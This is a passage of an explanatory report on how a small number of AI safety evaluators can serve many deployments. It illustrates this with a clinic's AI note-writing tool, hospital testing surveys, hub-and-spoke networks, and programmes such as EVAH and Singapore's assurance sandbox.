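# Sharing scarce AI safety evaluators across many deployments

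## What does AI safety evaluation require, and how scarce are the people who can do it?

AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could harm people, how, and how often. Far more organisations use AI than could ever employ someone able to do this testing. One response is for a small team of specialists to serve many organisations through central services, periodic visits and local staff whom it trains. Older professions have long shared their experts in this way, but the practice is new in AI, and there is little direct evidence on how well it works there. The evidence on the shortage is better and comes directly from AI, mostly from American hospitals, the British market for AI testing and a handful of organisations that test the most advanced models.

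### A clinic buys a note-writing tool

Suppose a community clinic buys an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The company that built the tool is the developer. The clinic is the deployer, because it uses the tool in its work. The tool as it runs there, with that clinic's patients, doctors and record system, is a deployment, and the clinic is its site. If the developer sells the tool to 400 clinics, there is one product but 400 deployments, any of which could go wrong in its own way.

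Two kinds of testing are relevant to the purchase. Model evaluation examines a model's abilities and behaviour apart from any particular use. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Local evaluation tests the system with the site's own data, users and routine. For the clinic, that means real consultations in its own rooms, with its patients' accents, its interpreters and its note templates.

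A good result in model evaluation is a weak guide to the local one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure such results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that each widening of scope, from a model to a whole system and then to several systems acting together, brings in more sources of variation. Her point cuts both ways for the clinic, since local evaluation gets closer to what matters and is also harder to do well. (Both researchers had more autonomous systems in mind than a note-writer.)

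### The work and the skills

An evaluation of the clinic's tool would involve roughly the following.

| Step | At the clinic | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Name the possible harms | A missing allergy, a wrong dose, a symptom the patient never mentioned, a recording made without consent | Clinical judgement, knowledge of how language models fail, privacy law |
| Build test cases | Real or acted consultations, each with a reference note that clinicians have agreed on, including interpreters and people talking over each other | Clinical knowledge, test design |
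| Measure errors | Compare drafts with reference notes, grade mistakes by severity, compare groups of patients | Statistics, plus clinicians to do the grading |
| Check how staff use the output | Watch whether doctors read a draft before they sign it, and what they correct | Observation and interviewing, familiarity with the clinic's routine |
| Monitor afterwards | Review a sample of notes each month, log complaints, test again when the developer updates the tool | Data handling, and enough authority to switch the tool off |

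The clinic has no settled manual for these steps. Predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's return to hospital, has been used in medicine for decades, but tools that generate text are newer. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) write in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that the science of making sure generative tools are accurate, fair and safe is still emerging. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient. Generated notes are harder to evaluate, partly because a consultation has many acceptable notes and somebody has to judge each one.

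That judging takes time. Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 note in 100 contains a serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, that chance falls below 5% only when n reaches 299, so a clinician has to check 299 notes and find no serious errors. If one turns up, the clinician has to check about 470 in total and find no others. At an assumed ten minutes a note, 299 notes take about 50 hours. For the same confidence about patients who speak through an interpreter, the clinic needs another 299 notes from those patients alone.

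Statistics would not reveal that a doctor signs every draft unread. Someone has to watch the doctor work to see that, and people who can calculate a sample size often don't know what a rushed afternoon clinic looks like. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports a similar mix of required skills, based on research with the Alan Turing Institute on AI auditors. Every audit role needed knowledge of risks and mitigations, of regulation and ethics, and of the sector in question. Technical roles also needed a deeper understanding of complex AI systems, and governance roles needed more leadership and strategy skills. Many people have one or two of these skills, but employers struggle to find people with the full combination.

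### How many deployers test what they use

The best-known measure of local testing comes from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues. They analysed the answers of 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients.

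*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a newer federal analysis, compares the 2023 survey with the 2024 survey and shows improvement. It separates hospitals that checked most or all of their models from those that checked only some or a few. Its 2023 figures for "most or all" nearly match Nong's, so her percentages probably leave out hospitals that tested only a model or two.

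| Analysis | Year of data | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | 61% | 44% | not reported |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | 63% | 44% | not asked |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 66% | 53% | 53% |

Both sets of 2024 figures come from the same survey. Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals with models outside the electronic record system, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

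Testing reportedly rose by 8 to 13 percentage points in a year, but there are reasons to doubt that the problem is solving itself. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not reply. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, yet Chang and colleagues note that in 2024, 15% of the hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" on accuracy checks and 21% on bias. The questions also concern testing on the hospital's own data, which is only part of local evaluation, so a hospital can count among the 71% even if no one has watched a nurse use a score.

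Testing is also uneven across hospitals. Nong's team found it more often in hospitals with higher margins, those that belonged to a larger system and those that built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the team attributed the last of these to skill, because building a model and evaluating one take similar expertise. A rural hospital that buys a product off the shelf, perhaps designed around quite different patients, has more reason to check it than a teaching hospital that built its own, but has fewer people who could. More evaluators would solve only part of the problem. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers suggested for skipping evaluation, including cost, underestimated harms, a lack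 of financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it.

Hospitals are adopting generative tools, such as the clinic's note-writer, faster than they are making testing routine. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models, 40% of those that routinely checked the models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch also used generative AI, compared with 28% of those that did none of the three. Only 20% of the first group neither used generative AI nor planned to within a year, compared with 52% of the second. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, an analysis of 2,203 hospitals that answered the 2025 survey, found that more hospitals used generative AI than predictive AI.

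None of these surveys covers community clinics, but clinics are presumably worse off, since they usually have less money and fewer technical staff than even small hospitals.

### The supply of evaluators

The UK government estimates that the wider AI assurance sector, which covers governance advice and certification as well as testing, employs 12,500 people. Its count of firms is less certain. The ministerial foreword gives 524 companies in the market, while the main text gives 161 UK-based firms, with no explanation of the difference. Firms, especially smaller ones, report trouble attracting and keeping people with the right skills. They mostly train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use, and newcomers have no clear route into the work. The government plans to start with a consortium that will draw up a skills framework and a code of ethics,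 with professional certification to come later. This may help employers recognise competent evaluators, but it will take years to produce many more of them.

The organisations that test the most advanced models are tiny by comparison, and money recently stopped being their tightest limit. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports these figures and puts METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it after its spin-out in December 2023, and about 30 in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* in 2026. Its staff has therefore grown at most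 two and a half times while its funding has grown more than fivefold, although the $71 million is pledged and the 2024 figure is money received.

Accounts of METR's hiring differ. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the funds. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" for a run of good hires. Both accounts can be true if METR gets excellent applicants but needs more of them than exist.

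Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from 8 employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million, CNBC reported. Developers pay Vals for its tests, according to Inc. Russia, while METR accepts no payment for evaluations but does take free model access and computing credits from AI companies.

Meanwhile, demand has jumped. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. One such engagement can absorb a large part of a small organisation. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, another evaluator, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months of specialist labour for a single developer. Hatheway (2026) claims in *The White House Wants to Vet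 AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the laboratories that build them. Her article is an opinion piece, but the claim fits the staff numbers.

METR and Apollo focus on the models and the companies that make them. The clinic needs someone to do local evaluation, and the British total of 12,500 does not show how many people do that work.

### Do deployers need evaluators at all?

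*Don't just aim for frontier labs*, an essay by an employee of a software company, argues that safety work belongs wherever organisations deploy AI, as well as where they build it. Its author worries that near-term harm will be worse if experienced safety people avoid ordinary companies. The hospital evidence gives the essay's argument some support, since a product that works for one patient population may fail for another. A developer also cannot see whether the clinic's doctors have stopped reading the drafts.

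But if the tool confuses two drugs with similar names, it will do so in all 400 clinics, and it makes little sense for each one to spend 50 hours finding that out. The developer could test once, across many accents, specialties and record systems, and publish the results. Fierce Healthcare reports that Nong's team names better information from developers as one possible remedy, along with help for hospitals to build their own capacity. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, a US federal rule has already required developers of certified health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools.

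The strength of this reply depends on where the faults come from. Developers should find the faults that occur wherever the product is used, and better testing by them would save deployers a great deal of work. But even a very thorough developer will miss faults that arise from the site, such as those caused by an unusual mix of patients or by staff who habitually sign documents without reading them. The hospital surveys don't show what share of faults is of each kind, because they record whether hospitals ran checks, not what the checks found. Published test results help a clinic only if someone there can read them and tell whether the patients in the test resemble the clinic's own.

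Better developers would probably reduce the clinic's need for evaluation without removing it. The remaining work might take a skilled evaluator a few weeks before launch and some hours a month afterwards. That is too little to justify a salaried post, but the work still has to be done, so it makes practical sense to share an evaluator with other clinics.

Sharing evaluators can cause delays, dependence and uneven quality. A clinic waiting for the specialists either leaves a useful tool idle or runs it unchecked. If the clinic's own staff never learn to spot problems, its safety lapses whenever the specialists are busy or their funding ends. Two clinics using the same tool with the same fault can also get different verdicts because different people tested it in different ways.

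## What are the ways of sharing a small team of evaluators?

A clinic that needs a few weeks of an evaluator's time could get it in at least six ways. They differ mainly in where the specialists work, who starts an evaluation, and who still understands the tool after the evaluation ends. These differences largely determine whether the main problem is delay, dependence or uneven quality. Several AI programmes now each use one of these arrangements, but they have published more about their plans than about their results, so most of the evidence on performance comes from other fields, especially hospitals.

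### Six arrangements compared

The simplest arrangement is a central service. The clinic asks a hub, the central team with the specialist expertise, to test its note-writing tool, and the hub sends back a report.

A hub can also train a local evaluator at each clinic, perhaps a nurse who is comfortable with data, to run the routine tests and call the specialists about anything difficult. The clinic is then a spoke, a site that draws on the hub but keeps some of its own staff for the work. The Health AI Partnership, an American healthcare network, has piloted roughly this kind of support for smaller providers.

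A travelling team does the testing itself and visits each clinic in turn. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a single organisation for weeks or longer. A roster lists experts who keep their usual jobs at universities or companies and whom several bodies may call for help. In a matching scheme, a coordinating centre pairs each deployer with an independent testing firm, so each firm acts as a small hub for the deployers it takes on.

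| Arrangement | Where the specialists sit | Who starts the work | Who keeps the knowledge | Failure it most invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central service on request | At the hub | The deployer, by asking | The hub; the site gets a report | Delay, when many sites ask at once |
| Hub with trained staff at each spoke | At the hub, with a local evaluator at each site | The local evaluator for routine tests, the hub for difficult ones | Both | Uneven quality, because local evaluators differ in skill |
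| Travelling team | On the road between sites | The team, by its timetable | Mostly the team | Delay, between one visit and the next |
| Embedded evaluators | Inside one organisation | The evaluators and their host, day by day | The evaluators, and the host if it learns from them in time | Dependence, which shows when they leave |
| Roster of experts | In their own jobs elsewhere | Any body with the right to call them | Each expert separately | Uneven quality, because a different expert comes each time |
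| Matching with testing firms | In independent firms | The deployer, by applying | The firm; the coordinating centre can collect general lessons | Uneven quality, because firms use different methods |

The last column rests on reasoning about how each arrangement works. Nobody appears to have compared all six in AI evaluation.

A central service can only help a clinic that asks, and a clinic where doctors sign drafts unread may not know that anything is wrong. A travelling team comes whether or not the clinic has noticed a problem, but on its own timetable. If the developer updates the tool a week after a visit and the team returns once a year, the clinic runs an unchecked version for 51 weeks. A local evaluator would be there on the day of the update, though someone with a few days' training might miss a fault that a specialist would catch.

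The arrangements also spread knowledge differently. A central service learns a lot from seeing the same product in many places. If ten clinics send in notes that confuse the same two drugs, the service can tell that the product is probably at fault and warn the other 390. The clinics learn much less from reading a report, so they have to ask again next time. Experts on a roster take what they learn back to their own jobs, and unless somebody collects their reports, the next expert can't build on their work.

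Embedded evaluators learn far more about one organisation than a visitor could, but they take a lot of specialist time. The time that Apollo Research is committing to OpenAI could instead give 24 clinics a month of work each. No single clinic could justify that much effort for itself, and OpenAI may still be the better place for it, because a fault in a widely used model matters at every site that runs it.

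### The hospital network behind hub-and-spoke

The hub-and-spoke design is named after the wheel, and airlines made it familiar. Connecting every pair of ten cities directly takes 45 routes, while connecting one hub to the other nine takes nine. Hospitals use the design mainly to avoid duplicating equipment and specialists. *The hub-and-spoke organization design revisited* (Elrod and Fortenberry, 2017) describes a main campus that gets the heaviest investment and offers the most intensive treatment. Smaller sites provide basic care close to home and send difficult cases to the hub. If the distances grow too long, the network can add a second hub.

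One example is Willis-Knighton Health System, a hospital group in Shreveport, Louisiana, which adopted the hub-and-spoke design when it opened its second campus in 1983. Around the same time, DeSoto General Hospital, a struggling community hospital 37 miles away in Mansfield, asked Willis-Knighton for help. Willis-Knighton took over daily management, paid for improvements and ran the hospital as a spoke, while the community kept ownership. People in Mansfield could then get most of their care locally and travel to Shreveport for complex treatment. Two more rural hospitals, 33 and 60 miles from Shreveport, later joined as partner spokes.

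Elrod and Fortenberry claim five benefits:

- Consistency, because the hub sets policy for every site.
- Efficiency, because the network doesn't duplicate expensive technology and expertise.
- Quality, because specialists at one site see more patients.
- Coverage, because small sites need few resources and are easy to add.
- Agility, because the whole network can respond quickly to change.

The benefits of consistency, efficiency and quality should carry over fairly well to AI evaluation. One hub could use the same test at all 400 clinics, maintain one set of tools, and see more kinds of failure in a month than a local evaluator would in years.

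The paper also lists four risks. Hubs become congested when spokes send more patients than the hub can treat. Spokes become overextended when the journey to the hub is too long. Staff at the spokes may want more autonomy and come to resent orders from the hub. Transport breakdowns can cut a spoke off.

For evaluators, congestion means a queue of untested tools. The transport problems change more, because a deployment can't travel to the hub the way a patient travels to a specialist. The clinic can send the hub a sample of notes if privacy rules allow it, but somebody still has to visit the clinic to see whether doctors read the drafts. Permission to share records may therefore be an obstacle as often as distance is. Resentment seems likely to remain the same. A hub that orders a clinic to switch off a tool its doctors like will need a good explanation, and probably someone local whom the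 doctors trust.

Elrod and Fortenberry write that these risks "never materialized" at Willis-Knighton, but Elrod worked there, and the article is an account of his own organisation's success. It gives no waiting times, patient outcomes or comparison with rural hospitals that stayed independent or found another kind of partner. They say the three hospitals would probably have closed without the partnership. That may well be true, but management expertise and new money could have saved them under a different design. The article is decent evidence that such a network can last for more than thirty years, but weak evidence that the hub-and-spoke design was the reason.

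They argue that an additional spoke has a negligible effect on the rest of the network, provided that the hub makes room for the extra referrals. This claim is especially doubtful for AI evaluation. At Willis-Knighton, each referral also brought the hub a patient and therefore income, which could help pay for the extra capacity. A referral to an evaluation hub brings work but no income unless the spoke or a funder pays for it, and without that payment every new clinic takes hours away from the others.

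A network can limit referrals by passing on only the cases that need more expertise. Radosavljević and Lazevski (2026) studied how four European countries provide equipment for people with disabilities in *A modified hybrid hub-spoke model for assistive technology*. In Norway, local offices and municipalities handle routine cases, 16 regional centres take more complex ones, and a central unit deals with rare ones. In the same way, a local evaluator could check 50 ordinary notes and send the hub only the five that might contain a serious error.

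Norway has one of the most developed systems in Europe, but its officials and experts still reported gaps in training for municipal staff and trouble finding out whether people use their equipment. Radosavljević and Lazevski recommend a similar division of cases for Serbia. They tested whether the plan was feasible there, but not whether it improved care.

### Hub-and-spoke in a company and in a country

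A company can run hub-and-spoke more easily than a group of independent clinics can, because the same management controls the hub and the spokes. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in January 2021 that the company had borrowed its hub-and-spoke design from its work on privacy, security and accessibility. The hub included the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, along with groups of researchers and engineers. The spokes were "Responsible AI Champs", named employees across the business who helped colleagues spot problems and bring hard ones to the hub.

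In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put the number of people working on responsible AI at nearly 350, of whom 129 did so full-time. That is fewer than two part-time contributors for each full-time one, and 400 clinics sharing one small hub could not hope for anything close to it. Nor did Microsoft's wealth protect everyone who did this work. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers to apply the company's principles and had about 30 members at its peak. The Office of Responsible AI stayed. (Microsoft may have rearranged these roles since 2023, and the descriptions of how well the network functions are the company's own.)

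India plans to use a hub-and-spoke model nationwide, but it has not finished setting up the hub. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. Research institutions and private companies would join the hub and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In May 2025 the mission wrote that the institute "has been established" and invited universities, companies, government agencies and others to become partners. Each partner would open a "cell" to do work that the institute assigned according to the partner's expertise.

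Later reports, however, show that India has some of the research that the spokes were meant to do, but not yet a working hub. In May 2026 the mission advertised for a director, whose duties in IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) include finalising the institute's scope of work and making the hub-and-spoke model operational. In late July, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, still described the institute as being set up. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, spoke of the institute's formal constitution as still to come. Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reports him as saying that 13 projects were already in place under the mission's safety programme and that more would follow.

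The planned spokes also differ from Louisiana's. DeSoto General Hospital treated patients and sent the hard cases to Shreveport. India's cells would mostly build tools, tests and guidelines on the institute's instructions, and IndiaAI calls them its "decentralised capacity". That makes them closer to branch offices of the hub than to sites that need its help. They could produce good tests in Indian languages, but a district hospital with a new AI tool would still have to find someone to run the tests.

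The need could become large before the institute is ready. ANI reports that the mission has identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries. In the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, policy analyst Rudra Chaudhuri argues that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users. He is campaigning for the institute, but his account of its unfinished state matches the official record.

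### Central advice for local teams

The Evidence for AI in Health programme (EVAH) leaves much more of the work to local teams. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are jointly spending US$60 million over three years on evaluations of health AI in low- and middle-income countries, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. Two research organisations coordinate the programme: the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center (APHRC) in Nairobi. They run the proposal review and advise on study design, while local teams carry out the evaluations, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* (2026). APHRC is also responsible for strengthening evaluation skills in Africa.

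The rules are meant to keep money and knowledge in the regions where people use the tools. J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) requires the lead applicant to be a registered organisation working in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, with a project leader who lives in the region. At least 80% of the funds must go to organisations based there.

The studies should also cover much more than the accuracy checks that American hospitals reported. J-PAL asks for evidence on health workers' routine, workload and trust in the tool, on differences between groups of patients, and on patients' health. An evaluation like that would have a good chance of detecting the problem if nobody reads the drafts.

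It is a slow and expensive way to serve many sites, though. EVAH offers up to $1 million for a 3-to-12-month study of a tool in early use, and up to $3 million for a 12-to-24-month study of a tool's effects at scale. If every grant were the maximum, $60 million would pay for 60 of the smaller studies or 20 of the larger ones, before running costs. A two-year study that began in July 2026 would finish in July 2028, and the developer would probably have changed the tool several times by then.

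EVAH also favours places that already have some expertise. Applicants must show experience in health systems research or impact evaluation, or bring in a partner who has it. The rule is a reasonable way to protect quality, but a clinic with no evaluator and no university nearby will struggle to apply.

The programme has no results yet. Proposals were due on 1 April 2026, and J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* (2026) gives June as the expected date for a first answer, followed by each funder's own checks. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* lists the call as closed, but no public list of awards seems to have appeared by early October.

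In a much cheaper programme, deployers develop their own tests alongside one another. The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that use technology, and its partner Endless Health are giving ten health organisations $20,000 each to do this over 120 days. The ten include Jacaranda Health and Penda Health in Kenya and Armman in India. Each organisation collects data from its real services, defines what counts as a good or harmful answer, runs the tests and documents its methods. The organisers will release the results under open licences.

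This costs a fiftieth of EVAH's smaller maximum grant, so it could reach many more sites, and the deployers would keep the knowledge. However, the organisers say that it covers only how the model performs, and that testing how people use the product would take more money and expertise. It would therefore not cover the clinic's unread drafts.

### Rosters and matching schemes

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for a roster of independent experts, called the scientific panel. Its main job is to help the European Commission supervise general-purpose models. Under Article 69, member states may also call on these experts when they enforce the Act, and may have to pay fees for the help. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and that summer invited applications for up to 60 places.

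If all 27 member states asked for help at once, sixty experts would be only about two for each, and the Commission needs the experts too. A small country that could never employ a specialist in, say, attacks on language models would gain a lot from borrowing one for a week. But the experts have other jobs, so help may come late, and two countries with similar cases may get experts who work differently.

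The clinic could not use the roster, because only public authorities may call the experts. The same restriction applies to the testing support structures in Article 84, which would give the EU a central service on request. Both would help national authorities investigate products already on the market. The clinic would benefit only indirectly, when an authority made a developer fix a fault.

Singapore's matching scheme is open to deployers themselves, and it is the only AI programme here in which outside specialists have already tested many real deployments. In February 2025 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a pilot to test generative AI applications. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, with one or two firms for each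 deployer. Some pairs found each other, and the foundation helped to match the rest. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the others from eight other places. Nearly all the applications were already in use, mostly with a person checking their output.

The organisers started from the view that most AI testing looks at the underlying models and so misses problems in the finished application. The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons. First, testers can't judge the risk without knowing the use, because a mistake that hardly matters in a customer service chatbot may be unacceptable in a clinical tool. Second, an application connects the model to an organisation's own data, processes and computer systems, and each connection can fail. For example, the clinical tool might summarise a consultation perfectly but then copy in the wrong patient's allergy list, a fault that testing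 the model alone would not find.

The pilot's organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). This is fairly discouraging for anyone who hopes that software will soon replace scarce evaluators. However, participants drew this lesson from their own experience, and many of them sell testing services, so they had some interest in drawing it.

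Singapore has since made the scheme permanent. It reopened in July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which the OECD's policy database lists as ongoing, and deployers and testers can join when they are ready. The organisers also drew up a starter kit of voluntary guidelines to try to reduce differences between testers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit at first covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to deliberate attack.

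In May 2026 the government announced that the foundation would accredit testing firms so that deployers could recognise competent ones (EDB, 2026). Singapore has also proposed an international standard. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that promotes local business, expects the standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

These measures address uneven quality, the main weakness of a matching scheme, but do less about scarcity. The pilot had almost as many testing firms as deployers, so it showed that a coordinating centre can help deployers find specialists, but not that a few specialists can serve many sites. The scheme might still increase the supply of testers over time if steady demand leads firms to hire and train more.

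A clinic that joined would also need someone to explain to the testing firm which errors in a note are dangerous, provide consultations that resemble the clinic's own, and change the routine if the results were bad.

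## What should the central team do, and what must be done on site?

A hub should handle the questions that have the same answer at every site, and each site should handle those whose answer depends on its own data, users and routine. For example, the hub should check whether the note-writing tool confuses drug names, while each clinic should check whether its staff read the drafts. The evidence for this division comes mostly from AI tools in American hospitals. There is fairly good evidence on why sites need their own checks, but much less on how well a hub can help with them.

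### Dividing up the clinic's evaluation

For the note-writing tool, the rule gives roughly this division.

| Work | What the hub does for everyone | What the clinic does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the tool | Runs a large common test with many accents, specialties and drug names | Checks a sample of notes from its own consultations |
| Test software | Builds and maintains it | Runs it and reports what breaks |
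| Vendor documents | Questions the developer and explains the answers | Compares the patients in the developer's tests with its own |
| Contract | Drafts standard terms, such as notice of updates and access to error logs | Adds local requirements and signs |
| Staff routine | Supplies a checklist for observers | Watches doctors use the drafts |
| Consequences of error | Collects incidents from all sites | Decides which errors are dangerous there and who can switch the tool off |
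| Updates | Tests each new version | Repeats a short check before relying on it |

The central team should build the common test because doing so takes rare skills and a lot of money. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues include both among their criteria for choosing who should develop a test in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. They add that AI companies often have the expertise but also a conflict of interest, since they gain from a favourable result. Their memo concerns tests of models for governments, but the same reasoning favours a hub independent of the note-writer's developer. They also warn that people may need to know in detail how a test was built before they can interpret its results, so the hub should give the clinic those details along with the score.

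Vendor documents are hard to interpret too. The Health AI Partnership, the American network that has piloted support for smaller providers, gave its sites a form for AI vendors to fill in. One of the organisers recalled in the interview *Executive Insights* that a clinic said it wouldn't know what the vendor's replies meant. A specialist at the hub could read the replies once for every clinic. Duke University's health innovation institute, which is closely involved in the partnership, puts such information on a "Model Facts" label for clinicians. The label, described in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025), covers a tool's purpose and performance, when to use it and when not to.

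The hub has an advantage in negotiating contracts partly because of its size. Mark Sendak, the partnership's co-lead, points out in Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* that small organisations lack the purchasing power of Duke or the Mayo Clinic. A developer can ignore one clinic that asks for notice of updates, but probably not 400. Clinics can also share what they learn before they buy. The Massachusetts League of Community Health Centers asks its members to include League staff in their meetings with AI vendors, so that the whole network can learn from each conversation.

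When a model is updated, both the central team and the site need to check it. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes an October 2024 workshop whose participants recommended that organisations integrating generative models keep re-testing them, because the models change. If the central team tests the new version overnight, the clinic only needs a short check that the tool still works with its own templates and record system.

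Some central software can help with local data. Record systems often hold the same blood test or drug under several names, and an analyst has to group these entries before testing a model. Balu and Hasan's figures for three projects at Duke show that the team could reuse 457 existing groupings and had to write only 126 new ones. The team still ran between 389 and 1,034 data-quality checks on each project. The projects were all in one health system, and a clinic with a different record system would probably have to redo more of the groupings.

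A hub can also be wrong about what stays the same across sites. It might test the note-writer on clean recordings and never notice that the tool drops words in a room with a noisy air conditioner. The hub can guard against this with little effort by running a new test at three or four very different sites before making it a central task. If the results agree, later sites can skip the test.

### The same alarm with different patients

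Many hospital AI tools raise alarms about patients who may have a dangerous condition. Developers usually describe a tool's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not raise one.

Suppose a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the tool raises an alarm for 80 of them. It also raises an alarm for 10% of the 900 who are well, or 90 people. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, are correct.

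At a clinic where 2% of patients have the condition, 20 of every 1,000 are ill and the tool catches 16. It also raises 98 false alarms among the 980 who are well. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |
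| False alarms for each correct one | about 1 | about 6 |

If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients with the condition, the share of alarms that are correct is

s × p ÷ [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)].

This share is called the positive predictive value. The tool is the same at both sites, but a nurse at the hospital finds that nearly half the alarms are real, while a nurse at the clinic finds six false alarms for every real one and may well stop responding. Whether 98 false alarms are tolerable depends on what is done to the patient after each one. Giving 98 people an unnecessary quick blood test may be acceptable to find 16 patients, but giving them an unnecessary night in intensive care would not be.

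For this calculation, the clinic only has to count how many of its patients have the condition, not test the tool. The hub can then put that number into the formula. But the formula is only accurate if sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, and they may not be. If the clinic sees people earlier in their illness, when the signs are weaker, the tool could catch fewer than 80% of them. To find out, someone has to test the tool on the clinic's own patients.

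Small sites have trouble measuring a tool's sensitivity on their own. Only 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have the condition. If the tool catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, too wide to be much use. Ten similar clinics with 200 cases in total could narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. So some local evidence is better gathered on site and analysed at the hub, provided the clinics really are similar.

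### What the sepsis trials found

The best-known example of a medical tool that works in one place and fails in another concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics can save lives. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that the same AI tool, with workflows adapted to each site, reduced deaths from sepsis in one setting and was ineffective in another, but the two randomised trials it cites do not support this. The trials, at MetroHealth in Cleveland and Stanford Hospital in California, tested different alerts, and neither found a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

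| | MetroHealth, Cleveland | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A statistical model from Epic, a maker of health record systems | Fixed criteria for infection, inflammation and failing organs |
| Setting | Emergency department, 2019 | Medical and surgical wards, from late 2014 |
| Who got the alert | Emergency staff and pharmacists | A crisis nurse and, for medical patients, their doctors |
| Patients in the analysis | 598 | 1,123 |
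| Main measure, with the alert and without | Time to antibiotics: 2.3 and 3.0 hours | New antibiotic orders within three hours: 35% and 37% |
| Deaths in hospital, with the alert and without | 4.6% and 8.0% | 6.2% and 6.8% |

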